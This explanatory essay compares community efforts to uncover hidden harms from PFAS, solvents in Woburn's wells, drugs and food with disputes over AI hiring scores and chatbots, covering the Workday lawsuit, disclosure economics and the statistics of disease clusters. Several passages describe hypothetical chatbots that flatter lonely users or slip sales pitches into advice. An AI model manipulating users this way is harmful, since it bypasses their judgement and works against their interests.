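# How affected communities forced disclosure of hidden chemical, drug and food harms, and what carries over to AI

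## Harms that the producer can see and the affected people cannot

A hidden harm is one whose existence, cause or extent the injured person cannot establish from their own experience. Industrial chemicals, medicines and contaminated food have all caused hidden harms, and the producer (the firm that made or sold the product) often had evidence that the injured people lacked. Affected communities, the people who bear a product's harm or risk but did not make it, got at that evidence by keeping their own records, paying for tests, suing, and campaigning for laws that require firms to publish it. Similar disputes have since arisen over artificial intelligence, where the harm may be a discriminatory score or a conversation that steers someone against their own interests.

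Sandy Wynn-Stelt and her husband Joel moved to a wooded part of Kent County, Michigan, in 1992. According to Inside Climate News' *Michigan's Other Water Crisis*, Joel died of liver cancer in 2016, within three weeks of his diagnosis, and a year later the state's environmental agency found extremely high levels of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, in their well. Wynn-Stelt, who later developed thyroid cancer, told The Hill (Frazin, 2022) that she would still be drinking the water if nobody had tested it.

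Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and got none of them. According to Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived within an hour or outside business hours. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this.

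Software of this sort contains a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The developer, the firm that builds the system, trains the model by having a computer work through many examples and adjust the numbers until inputs produce the kind of output the developer wants, such as a score, a ranking or a chatbot's reply. One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and reports the fit to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). An employer that switches the feature on is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system on people. A log is the stored record of what went into the model and what came out. Developers replace models and deployers change settings,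 so running the software again may not reproduce last year's score, and the log may be the only record of it.

### Four kinds of hiddenness

Nobody in the Wynn-Stelts' case could sense the exposure, because PFAS do not alter the taste, smell or colour of water. The Houston Herald reports that a few parts per trillion can affect health over a long period. More than 40 million Americans drink from private supplies, and no nationwide rule requires anyone to test these for PFAS. EPA (2025), the federal environmental regulator, tells well owners that it neither regulates private wells nor recommends standards for them. Food contamination often goes unnoticed at first too, because diners cannot taste the lead or bacteria. Once somebody thinks of testing the water or food, a laboratory can establish whether the substance is there without the producer's help. Job applicants have no equivalent sample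 to test. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik complain that applicants cannot tell whether a model from the hiring-software firm Eightfold scored them at all.

Other people feel the injury but cannot find its cause. Drug side effects are the usual example. Patients know which pill they took, but a side effect may look like an ordinary illness or like the illness the pill was supposed to treat. Someone with food poisoning has typically eaten a dozen things since the meal that caused it, so investigators ask both the sick and the well what they ate. Chemical exposure presents the same problem once a test has detected it. The sample from the Wynn-Stelts' well showed PFAS in the water, but it could not show what caused Joel's liver cancer, because people who never drank PFAS also get that cancer.

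Some harms can be seen only by comparing many people. Suppose that 1,000 applicants over forty and 1,000 equally qualified younger ones seek similar jobs, and that hiring software labels 300 of the younger group "strong" but only 200 of the older. At the younger group's rate, 300 older applicants would have received the label, so the older group has lost 100 labels. But 800 older applicants went without one, 700 of them would have gone without it anyway, and no single file shows whether that applicant is one of the 100. Even if all 800 complained, their complaints would prove little without the number of people exposed and a second group for comparison. A drug that slightly raises the rate of a common event, such as a heart attack, is hard to detect for the same reason, because no doctor sees anything odd in one patient.

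Biased outputs mostly fall into this category, and Mobley's age claim is an example. It relies on disparate impact, a legal theory that addresses unequal effects regardless of intent. The plaintiff must show a significant disparity for a protected group, identify the practice being challenged, and show that the practice caused the disparity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California let the age claim proceed collectively, reasoning that whether Workday's tools have such an effect on applicants over forty is a question with the same answer for every member of the collective.

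The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares this sort of bias to a low chemical dose. An automated rejection is easy to observe, while a system that consistently ranks some candidates lower does equally serious damage that is much harder to see. The essay also predicts that nobody will be able to identify the particular people harmed. That seems right for a modest shift in rates, like the invented one above, but it is too pessimistic where a log survives and someone can rerun the same application with only the age changed.

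Even a producer that holds the scores cannot see the disparity from them alone. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Workday argued that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age because the data from discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant material, contained no ages.

Finally, a person may know everything that happened and not regard it as harm. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, describe shipyard workers who took it for granted that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became the basis of a compensation claim only when they stopped accepting this as normal. Harm from manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses a person's judgement, is mainly of this kind. A chatbot that flatters a lonely user into staying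 online, or slips a sales pitch into advice, is most effective when the user thinks the decision was their own. That user may report being delighted, so a manipulative chatbot can score well in satisfaction surveys.

Outsiders can sometimes find an unrecognised harm without asking the victim. Felstiner and colleagues mention house buyers with unfair loan contracts, whom a researcher could identify from the loan documents. Chat logs could reveal harms in the same way, if outsiders could get them. Bot Mutiny describes a lawsuit over a 13-year-old's use of Google's chatbot Gemini. The complaint relies on activity records from a school laptop, and Gemini's replies appear there only where the girl pasted or repeated them.

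### From injury to claim

Felstiner and colleagues divided the path from injury to dispute into three steps: naming, blaming and claiming. A person names when they come to see an experience as an injury. They blame when they think someone is at fault and believe that something might be done about it. They claim when they ask the party they hold responsible for a remedy. The claim becomes a dispute if that party refuses, offers less, or delays. The shipyard worker names when he sees his breathlessness as a problem, blames when he holds his employer or the insulation manufacturer responsible, and claims when he asks for compensation. Few injuries get as far as a claim, and most drop out early.

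People do not name an injury when they cannot sense the exposure or do not recognise the harm. The Wynn-Stelts had no reason to think their tap water was harming them until the state tested it. When people know they are ill but not why, they name the illness but do not go on to blame anyone for it unless they pool what they know, as families in Woburn, Massachusetts, did over their children's leukaemia.

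Bias is harder to recognize, because a rejected applicant feels the disappointment but cannot feel the discrimination. Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, or to complain if they do. Rejected applicants can easily blame themselves by assuming that somebody better applied. Mobley had unusual clues. According to Clearinghouse, the court held in July 2024 that the number and timing of his rejections, together with his allegation of biased training data, made it plausible that the software was rejecting him automatically on grounds other than his qualifications. Speed is evidence of automation, though, and is little evidence of bias. An applicant with four rejections, all sent during office hours, could not have pointed to either their number or their timing.

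Manipulation is hard to fit into this scheme because an injurious experience is defined as one that the person who undergoes it disvalues. A user who is manipulated but content has had no such experience. Felstiner and colleagues acknowledged that anyone who wants to count injuries must either impose a definition or accept that people will classify the same experience differently. A chatbot's critic has to impose one, and its developer can fairly ask what justifies it. Perhaps the best reply is to ask users again once they have learned how the system influenced them. If they object then, disclosure has enabled them to recognize the experience as injurious, which is the step the scheme calls naming.

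Nobody knows how many hidden harms never lead to a claim. Felstiner and colleagues point out that asking shipyard workers about their symptoms changes what the workers notice. Fitzgerald and Dickins (1981), in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, add that the three stages are hard to separate and that many unperceived injuries will never enter any record.

Studies of AI disputes can also miss harms that affected people cannot see. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases in which affected people or their allies made explicit demands of an identifiable firm or authority. Affected individuals usually acted over a tangible loss of their own, while public-interest groups also took up harms that were diffuse or hard to attribute. This fits the pattern of harms stalling when the people affected cannot see them or trace their source. But the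 study included only cases with a specific demand and an identifiable target, so it could not capture harms that stalled before that point.

One person's successful claim can prompt others to make their own. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago woman who explained on television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. Felstiner and colleagues also warn that legal aid and small claims courts mostly help people who have already named an injury and found someone to blame, and may therefore widen the inequality they are meant to reduce. When harms are hidden, this is an argument for funding information about them before funding lawyers.

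In Mobley's case, more than 15,000 people joined the age claim after the court allowed notices to other applicants. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). One person can file hundreds of applications, so the two figures do not give a rate, but they suggest that publicity brought forward only a small part of the exposed population.

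### What firms can disclose, to whom, and who can compel it

Compelled disclosure is information that a producer releases because a court, law, regulator or public pressure leaves it no acceptable alternative. There are several kinds, and each helps answer a different question.

| What a producer can disclose | Chemical, drug or food | AI system | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the product is in use | Notice that a plant stores a solvent | Notice that a model scored an application | Exposure |
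| Its contents | Ingredients, doses, impurities | Training data, inputs the model uses, the deployer's settings | Possible causes |
| Test results | Animal studies, clinical trials, water samples | Error rates by group, audits, experiments on users | Size of the effect |
| Known injuries | Workers' illness records, side-effect reports | Complaints, incident reports, logs of harmful conversations | Harm in ordinary use |
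| Internal decisions | Memos on whether to warn customers | Messages on whether to launch or fix a feature | What the producer knew, and when |

In the AI column, "audit" means a systematic test of a system's outputs or records by someone outside the team that built it.

Who receives a disclosure matters as much as what it contains. A person who learns that a model labelled them "low" has something to challenge, but still cannot tell whether the model treats their group worse. A regulator can compare thousands of these labels, but may keep the results confidential. Publication lets anyone make the comparison. Producers resist it more than any other form of disclosure, often by calling the material a trade secret (commercially valuable information that a firm keeps confidential).

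Legislatures can pass right-to-know laws, which require disclosure of hazards to workers, residents or consumers without making them prove an injury first. In the United States, for example, employers must tell workers about toxic substances in the workplace. Regulators can demand records where a statute lets them, but their willingness to do so varies with the government of the day. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, backed Mobley, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Private suits like Mobley's can continue without the agencies' support. Customers, unions and journalists have no legal power to demand documents, though they can press companies to disclose.

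Courts compel the most detailed material through discovery, but claimants get little or none of it if the judge grants a motion to dismiss their complaint. The judge doesn't weigh evidence at that stage, and decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would make a plausible claim. Mobley's first complaint failed that test in January 2024, and the amended one passed in part six months later. Even if a case reaches discovery, a protective order can keep this material from the public.

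The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) shows how limited affected people's access to a producer's information can be. Job applicants name every employer to which they applied through Workday. Workday gives an outside administrator a list of the customers that used its AI features, and the administrator checks each applicant's employers against it. The parties then ask those employers how the software treated each person who joined the case. The judge left open whether the plaintiffs themselves could see the list, and gave them the burden of showing that the software had not recommended them.

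In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that for the overwhelming majority of members there was no evidence that its AI features had scored them. It also said that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison covers the kinds of outcome but not their rates, where a disparity would show. The judge will hear the motion on 9 March 2027.

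## Why producers stay silent or avoid testing

Workday chose which comparison to show the judge. Producers make similar choices long before any lawsuit, when they decide whether to measure a harm and whether to disclose the result. The economic theory of these choices begins with an argument that a seller cannot hide bad news for long.

### The unravelling argument

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the number off the label but may not lie. Buyers who read "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven and charged more. By the same logic, they take a blank label to mean an empty box. The seller therefore does best to print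 the true number. Paul Milgrom published a similar result in the same year, and economists call the effect unravelling.

With many producers, disclosure happens in steps. Suppose their safety scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and each producer can prove its score. If none of them publish, buyers assume every product scores the average, 50. Producers above 50 lose by this, so they publish. Buyers then know the remaining products score between 0 and 50, and value them at 25. Producers between 25 and 50 publish next, which lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and so on, until only a producer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing. On this argument, a ban on lying is enough to bring about disclosure, and no law has to require it.

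Grossman also considered qualities that are too costly to check, such as how well someone built a car. The seller can offer a warranty against a problem buyers will notice, such as a breakdown, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who refuses. Warranties help little with hidden harms, because a family drinking contaminated water can't make a claim for contamination they haven't noticed.

### Why it fails for hidden harms

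In Grossman's model, sellers make claims that anyone can easily check, such as the number of oranges in a box. He contrasted these with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy, and "our chatbot does not manipulate people" is closer to that promise. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), an experimental study of AI markets, notes that suppliers can advertise good scores on standard tests while under-reporting safety risks. Makers of healthier foods tend to volunteer the facts on their labels, while makers of less healthy ones often don't. In the model of *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), however, full disclosure returns when uncertainty is either very low or very high, so confusing information does not always make firms disclose less.

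Full unravelling, in which every firm discloses, also requires disclosure to be costless. In practice, a published test result may help competitors or plaintiffs. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models firms whose disclosure costs vary at random. If the model has an outcome in which some firms stay silent, full unravelling fails a test that economists use to rule out implausible outcomes. Firms can exaggerate these costs. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that developers and deployers may use opacity to escape accountability, and that disclosure can be worthwhile even when concerns about trade secrets are genuine.

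The biggest difficulty is that outsiders often cannot tell whether a producer has tested for a particular harm. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, showed that this is enough to stop the unravelling, because a silent producer may have bad results or none at all. Suppose there are 200 producers with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half of them have tested. The 100 untested producers have no results to publish, and their products average 50. A tested producer with a score below about 41 does better by staying silent too, because the silent group then averages about 41 and buyers pay accordingly. A producer that knows its product scores 5 can therefore sell it at the price of a 41. Even if nine in ten had tested, those scoring below about 24 would still gain by staying silent. The untested producers would like to prove that they have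 no results, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify this.

Unravelling also depends on the buyer being the person at risk. Workday's customers are employers, so a job applicant who assumes the worst about its scoring has no purchase to withhold. Neither do people who live beside a chemical plant. Producers do warn the people whose money they need. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) examines Microsoft's 2018 annual report, in which the company warned investors that datasets might "contain biased information" and that it could face legal liability and damage to its reputation. Microsoft did not name any group of people the AI would be used on.

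Paying customers also put no pressure on a producer over harms they overlook. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer that can release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. Suppose that a chatbot is worth $20 a month to a user but manipulates that user in ways that do $8 of harm. A user who takes the harm into account will pay at most $12, while one who overlooks it will pay up to $20, so the developer loses no sales revenue from the manipulation. In the model, a developer whose users overlook the harm runs a trial only if it fears a harm to third parties that it would also suffer. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that harms users overlook move the developer's choices further from society's interest than harms to third parties do.

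### When it pays not to know

A legislature might respond by requiring producers to disclose what they know, but a producer can comply by not testing, which leaves it with nothing to disclose. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, still favoured a disclosure duty for sellers, because in his model sellers who are allowed to hide bad results spend too much on acquiring information. Polinsky and Shavell later found that the duty could leave society better or worse off.

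In an invented example, a developer is deciding whether to spend $1 million testing a chatbot for manipulation. The test has an 80 per cent chance of a good result and a 20 per cent chance of a bad one. Publishing a good result would add $5 million to profits, publishing a bad one would reduce them by $30 million, and staying silent would leave them unchanged. The table compares four rules.

| Rule | Value of testing to the developer | What the developer does | What the public learns |
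|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $3 million gain | Tests | Good results only |
| Duty to tell | $3 million loss | Does not test | Nothing |
| Duty to test and tell | $3 million loss | Tests because it must | Good and bad results |
| Strict liability for all harm | $5 million gain | Tests and repairs | Perhaps nothing |

If the developer has no duty to disclose its test results, it withholds any bad news. It expects to gain $4 million from good news (80 per cent of $5 million) and pays $1 million for the test, leaving an expected gain of $3 million. If it must disclose the results, it also expects to lose $6 million from bad news (20 per cent of $30 million), so it would lose $3 million on average by testing.

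The example gives producers less reason to test than Polinsky and Shavell's model does. In the model, buyers correctly estimate the average risk of an untested product. A duty to disclose reduces testing without ending it, because a producer that knows the risk can set a better price. But buyers often don't suspect hidden harms at all. A producer under the duty can then expect to lose by testing, because a good result barely improves buyers' opinion of the product and a bad one lowers it sharply. The duty also makes silence look less suspicious, because buyers assume that a silent producer never tested.

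Polinsky and Shavell argue for letting producers stay silent about test results because more producers will then test, and more good news will reach buyers. That does little for an affected community, which needs the bad news. But the community is still better off with a hidden result than with no result, because a court or an employee may one day reveal it. A producer may also stop a study partway. ThePrint's *US filings allege Meta shut down internal research* (2025) reports an allegation that Meta ended a study after finding evidence that Facebook harmed users' mental health. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

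The theory assumes that producers have no private information about their products before they test them. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* drops that assumption and finds that mandatory disclosure is then no longer the ideal rule. AI developers seem closer to this second case. They may have read hundreds of complaints before anyone proposes a formal test, and those with the most worrying complaints have the most reason to skip it.

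Heavier penalties for hiding results may lead producers to disclose less. Dye (2017), in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, found that a seller discloses less often as either the damages or the chance of being caught rises. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for something the seller has not described. If so, the effect should be weaker where the injured people are not buyers.

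### Making producers test

A duty to test stops producers from choosing to stay ignorant, but somebody has to specify the test. Polinsky and Shavell note that US rules required bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress manufacturers to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. California could name the metals that baby-food makers must test for, but a regulator would struggle to write an equivalent test for manipulation by AI. AI reporting laws that cover only existing results let developers decide whether to test.

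Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and publish it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its own software is covered, and outsiders cannot see how the employer uses it. Employers that did run an audit had reason not to publish it, because a discrimination case could cost far more than the maximum fine of $547,500 a year, and no federal body had offered protection to employers whose audits revealed a disparity.

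Nearly all the published audits reported a ratio above 0.8, meaning the less-selected group was selected at more than four-fifths the rate of the most-selected group. (The invented example with 200 and 300 "strong" labels would score 0.67.) This pattern could arise because employers with bad results stayed silent, but fair software would also produce it. Enforcement of the law may tighten, because a critical audit of it gave the city a roadmap for identifying employers that do not comply, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

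US lenders offer a more encouraging precedent. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about bias testing in lending. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending. The main motive was fear of a bad examination by regulators, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint; private lawsuits mattered less. In employment, by contrast, the federal agency acts almost entirely on complaints, which people rarely make about harms they can't see. One interviewee saw no regular bias testing in insurance, and a lawyer explained that testing without a legal mandate could increase a firm's legal risk.

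One engineer said that lenders tested mostly for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Lenders were also nervous about collecting demographic data. Black and colleagues suggest that the law may be part of the reason, because it requires lenders that have such data to test for discrimination. A lender can avoid that duty by not collecting the data, much as a producer can avoid a duty to disclose harms by not testing for them.

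### Reasons to test anyway

Testing can also improve the product. If the developer in the example could avoid the $30 million loss by repairing a fault for $10 million before release, testing under a duty to tell would be worth $1 million and the developer would test. Bias may be cheap enough to repair. Some of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied built thousands of candidate models and picked the fairest of those that performed within one or two per cent of the best. Others refused to give up any accuracy. Manipulation looks more expensive to remove, because the feature that manipulates users may also keep them paying.

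Liability gives a producer a reason to test even if it never has to publish the results. The last row of the table assumes that a manipulative chatbot would do $40 million of harm, that a repair costs $10 million, and that the developer must pay for the harm however careful it was. Sales don't affect the calculation because customers who expect full compensation need not worry about the risk. Without a test, the developer expects to pay $8 million. Testing costs $1 million plus an expected $2 million in repairs, a saving of $5 million. But if people can prove only a tenth of the harm, skipping the test costs an expected $0.8 million, less than the $1 million test. Polinsky and Shavell find that the incentive to hide bad news remains under a negligence rule, where a firm that took proper care owes nothing.

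Courts can also treat avoidable ignorance as knowledge. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the product-liability principle that a seller is "charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", and argues for applying it to AI developers. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) suggests that skipping a quick, inexpensive check could count as wilful blindness, a deliberate choice not to know. These are scholars' proposals, but they suit AI well because a developer that keeps logs can start by searching them, whereas a chemical company may need years of animal studies to learn what its product does. In Europe, strict producer liability extends to software from December 2026, according to *Three Ceilings* (2026), though discrimination alone does not trigger it.

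The threat of liability can also make firms more secretive. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which legally protect firms that report risks. Injured people lose little if a safe harbour only stops regulators from fining a firm for reporting a problem, but if it also bars their lawsuits, they give up compensation in exchange for information.

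### What AI developers test and publish

Developers' own reports fit the theory fairly well. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, on how much detail they gave about bias, privacy and five other social impacts. On a scale from 0 to 3, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Some of that gap probably exists because outsiders who publish a study of bias have set out to measure it. The trend within developers' reports is better evidence. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. The decline has not been steady across the industry, and the average bias score rose from 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 for those released in the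 third.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, at a for-profit developer, said bias is "something we downplay" in the current political climate. The same person said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Developers reported more consistently on offensive content, and another interviewee linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. Customers can see an offensive reply and post it online, which they can't do with a disparity across thousands of job applicants.

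Readers cannot tell from a low score in these reports whether a developer never tested or tested and kept quiet. The same ambiguity lets a producer with a score of 5 pass for one with a 41. Outsiders also cannot easily work out the scale of a harm. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), no company publishes detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model, so even with a reliable count of injuries, outsiders would not know how many people were exposed and could not calculate a rate.

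## Records kept by the people affected

When a producer publishes nothing, the people affected can record who is ill, where they live and when the illness began. Families in Woburn, an industrial city of about 35,000 people near Boston, started doing this in the 1970s, and scientists argued over the evidence for the next twenty years.

### Woburn: from a list to a count

Anne Anderson's son Jimmy was three when doctors diagnosed his leukaemia in January 1972. At the hospital unit that treated him, Anderson kept recognising parents from her neighbourhood. She made a list of the sick children and came to suspect the tap water, which smelled and tasted foul. Kennedy (1989) recounts in *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer* that most people dismissed her as a distraught mother. Kennedy also reports that a state official nearly discovered the contamination in 1976. While trying out a new instrument,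 he got high solvent readings from two city wells, G and H, but he assumed the readings were wrong and used them to calibrate the device.

The state shut both wells in May 1979 after tests found industrial solvents, including trichloroethylene (TCE), in the water. Officials had tested the wells because someone had dumped barrels to the north that might have leaked into them, not because of Anderson's list. The barrels had not leaked into the wells. That October Anderson's minister, Bruce Young, told the mayor and the press about ten children in one part of the city who had developed leukaemia over fifteen years. A Boston specialist separately told the federal Centers for Disease Control that he had seen six cases from a six-block area.

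Massachusetts had no statistics on new cancer cases, so state investigators had to count them from Young's list, the specialist's patients and hospital records (Parker and Rosen, *Woburn Cancer Incidence and Environmental Hazards 1969–1978*, 1981). The investigators found 17 possible cases and dropped five: two children had fallen ill before 1969, one had a lymphoma, one developed leukaemia before moving to Woburn, and one lived in another town. That left 12 cases between 1969 and 1979, compared with 5.3 expected at national rates.

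### How unlikely were twelve cases?

The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when rare events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly *k* cases is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!. With λ at 5.3, the chances of 0 to 11 cases add up to 0.9916, so the chance of 12 or more is 0.0084, or about 1 in 119. Parker and Rosen reported the same figure, rounded to 0.008.

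That is the chance of seeing so many cases if nothing unusual was happening in Woburn. People often mistake it for the chance that nothing unusual was happening, and a footnote in the state's report contains this error. The difference matters because nobody picked Woburn at random. Among 1,000 cities of its size with ordinary leukaemia rates, about eight would have 12 or more cases by chance, and those are the cities where a parent would notice and call the health department.

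Drawing a smaller boundary after seeing the cases causes the same problem. Six of the 12 children lived in or on the edge of one census tract, which held 17 per cent of the city's children. For a tract chosen in advance, the chance of that is under 1 per cent. But Woburn had six tracts, and this one drew attention because of its cases. If the tracts had equal numbers of children, the chance that at least one of them would hold at least half the cases is about 5 per cent.

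Later cases weaken the suspicion that the earlier ones arose by chance. Doctors diagnosed seven more by the end of 1983, whereas the earlier expected rate implies about two. At that rate, the chance of seven or more is below 0.5 per cent. People were already watching Woburn when these cases appeared, so nobody had drawn the boundary to fit them.

Even a real cluster does not identify its cause, because neighbours share air, soil and schools as well as water. State investigators interviewed the parents of each sick child and of two healthy children of the same age and sex, one living nearby and one across the city. They found no relevant difference between the sick and healthy children. Families in east Woburn complained about the water whether or not their child was ill. Nobody had usable measurements of the wells' contamination before May 1979, and the investigators concluded that their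 findings "neither supported nor refuted" the water hypothesis.

### The Harvard survey

The residents' group For a Cleaner Environment (FACE) then worked with the Harvard statisticians Marvin Zelen and Stephen Lagakos. Volunteers telephoned 3,257 households between April and September 1982 and asked about pregnancies and children's illnesses. The statisticians combined the answers with a state model of the city's pipes, which estimated how much water from wells G and H reached each zone each month. A child whose home drew 30 per cent of its water from the wells for three years would have an exposure score of 0.9.

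The survey found that 21 per cent of the water drunk by the children with leukaemia had come from the two wells, compared with 10 per cent for a comparison group, the Harvard Crimson reported in 1984. The survey also linked well water to deaths around birth after 1970, to some birth defects and to kidney and lung disorders, though not to miscarriage.

The sociologist Phil Brown used Woburn as his main example of "popular epidemiology" (epidemiology is the study of how disease is distributed in populations). *Popular Epidemiology and Toxic Waste Contamination* (Brown 1992) defines this as a process in which laypeople gather data and direct experts' knowledge and resources to understand a disease, treat and prevent it, and remove the contaminants responsible. By this definition, Anderson's list was the first step, and recruiting the statisticians was as much a part of the process. Brown also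 found that residents and professionals disagree about what counts as good data and how much statistical significance to demand. Scientists risk their reputations if they announce a false cause, but families may go on drinking contaminated water while they wait for certainty.

PFAS contaminated the water in Merrimack, New Hampshire. According to *Making the invisible visible*, residents repeatedly asked state agencies to study the health effects, without success. In 2017 they began designing their own survey because they feared that nobody would otherwise document the illnesses people described in local forums.

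### Objections to the evidence, and replies

The Harvard study appeared in a statistics journal in 1986 with responses from other scientists. In one of these, *Comment*, MacMahon (1986) objected to the volunteer interviewers. Six of the 235 interviewers came from families with a leukaemia case, and some of those families were suing over the water. The Harvard team had found that leaving out those six barely changed the results. MacMahon thought this unsurprising because there were so few of them, and added that FACE members had also helped train the other interviewers.

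Respondents could also introduce error through recall bias, which arises when people who believe they were exposed remember or report more illness than people who don't. It could not have created the leukaemia cluster, because hospitals had confirmed every case, but it could have affected parents' reports of other disorders. The Harvard team sought medical records for 96 reported disorders, obtained 66 and confirmed 62, with no important difference between exposed and unexposed areas. Swan and Robins were not fully reassured. Near a hazardous waste site in Riverside, California, two-thirds of the miscarriages and low birth weights reported in the most exposed areas had proved to be errors, while none in the comparison area had. A study of solvents in drinking water elsewhere in California had found no such gap. Because the bias appears in some communities but not others, Swan and Robins recommended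 using medical records made before residents knew of the contamination.

Researchers can also test for exaggeration by asking about several illnesses. *Exposure to Asbestos-Containing Vermiculite Ore and Respiratory Symptoms* linked coughs among people from Libby, Montana, to childhood activities that had exposed them to contaminated ore. If residents had been overstating their illnesses, a similar link should have appeared for lung disease, but none did. The test is only moderately strong, because people can exaggerate a cough more easily than a doctor's diagnosis.

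Walter Rogan, a federal epidemiologist, raised the Texas sharpshooter problem, named after a marksman who fires at a wall and then paints a target around the holes. Everyone knew that the leukaemia cases were concentrated in east Woburn, so anything specific to that area, such as its post office, would appear to be linked to the disease. Comparing people within east Woburn avoids this problem. Swan and Robins made this comparison with the birth data and found little sign that harm increased with exposure to the well water. Deaths around birth rose with exposure after 1970, but heart defects fell.

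The leukaemia result also rested on very few children. Ross Prentice, a statistician, calculated that leaving out one particular case would raise the p-value for cumulative exposure from 0.06 to 0.42. MacMahon noted that children with any exposure had about three times the risk of those with none, but that the more detailed exposure score implied only about twice the risk at the average dose. He argued that if the water was to blame, the more detailed score should have shown the stronger link.

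Swan and Robins also raised a biological objection. No chemical found in the wells was an accepted cause of leukaemia, and they calculated that a worker breathing TCE at the legal limit absorbed about a thousand times as much as someone drinking three litres of the well water a day. They replied that a foetus might be far more sensitive than an adult worker, and that the wells might have been more contaminated before anyone tested them. They also blamed many of the survey's faults on lack of money. They observed that industry had spent heavily on criticising the Woburn and Love Canal studies, when it could have paid independent investigators to do careful ones from the start.

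### The lawsuit and the later study

Eight families had sued in May 1982. SERC's *Case Summary* (2007) explains that the judge divided the trial, so the jury first had to decide whether chemicals from the defendants' land had reached the wells. The families' medical evidence didn't help answer that question, but discovery did. Employees of a plant owned by W. R. Grace testified that workers tipped about a quart of TCE onto the ground each evening. Investigators also found dozens of decaying waste barrels on land that the food company Beatrice was responsible for.

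In July 1986 the jury, which never heard the evidence about leukaemia, found Grace liable and Beatrice not liable. Grace sought a mistrial because the jury's answers about when the contamination reached the wells were inconsistent, and then settled for $8 million. A third company, UniFirst, had already paid $1.05 million. Neither Grace nor UniFirst admitted responsibility. The families later learned that the defence had withheld a consultant's report on how chemicals moved underground. Environmental Law Reporter's *Anderson v. Beatrice Foods Co* (1990) records that an appeal court accepted the finding of deliberate misconduct but refused a new trial because no competent evidence showed that Beatrice had disposed of the chemicals.

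The best evidence about the water came eleven years after the verdict. The Massachusetts Department of Public Health's *Woburn Childhood Leukemia Follow-up Study* (1997) used an improved model of the pipes and followed up 21 cases diagnosed between 1969 and 1989. It compared the odds that sick and healthy children had been exposed to water from the wells. For exposure during the mother's pregnancy, those odds were 8.33 times as high among the sick children, and the risk rose with the amount of well water the household received. For exposure between birth and diagnosis, the ratio was only 1.18. The difference is consistent with the foetus being more vulnerable, but with so few cases the confidence interval for pregnancy ran from 0.73 to 94.67. The study also found a statistically significant link with breastfeeding that nobody could explain, though some links will appear by chance in a study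 with about twenty cases and dozens of questions.

The families obtained money, several official studies and an Environmental Protection Agency clean-up plan costing up to $70 million, paid for by the responsible businesses. They never obtained an admission or a ruling on what had made their children ill. The Woburn Advisory Panel (1985), a group of experts convened by the state, proposed monitoring the health of local infants and children after residents repeatedly asked for it at public meetings. The resulting study found that birth defects were generally no more common in Woburn than in twelve surrounding communities.

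### Patients and diners

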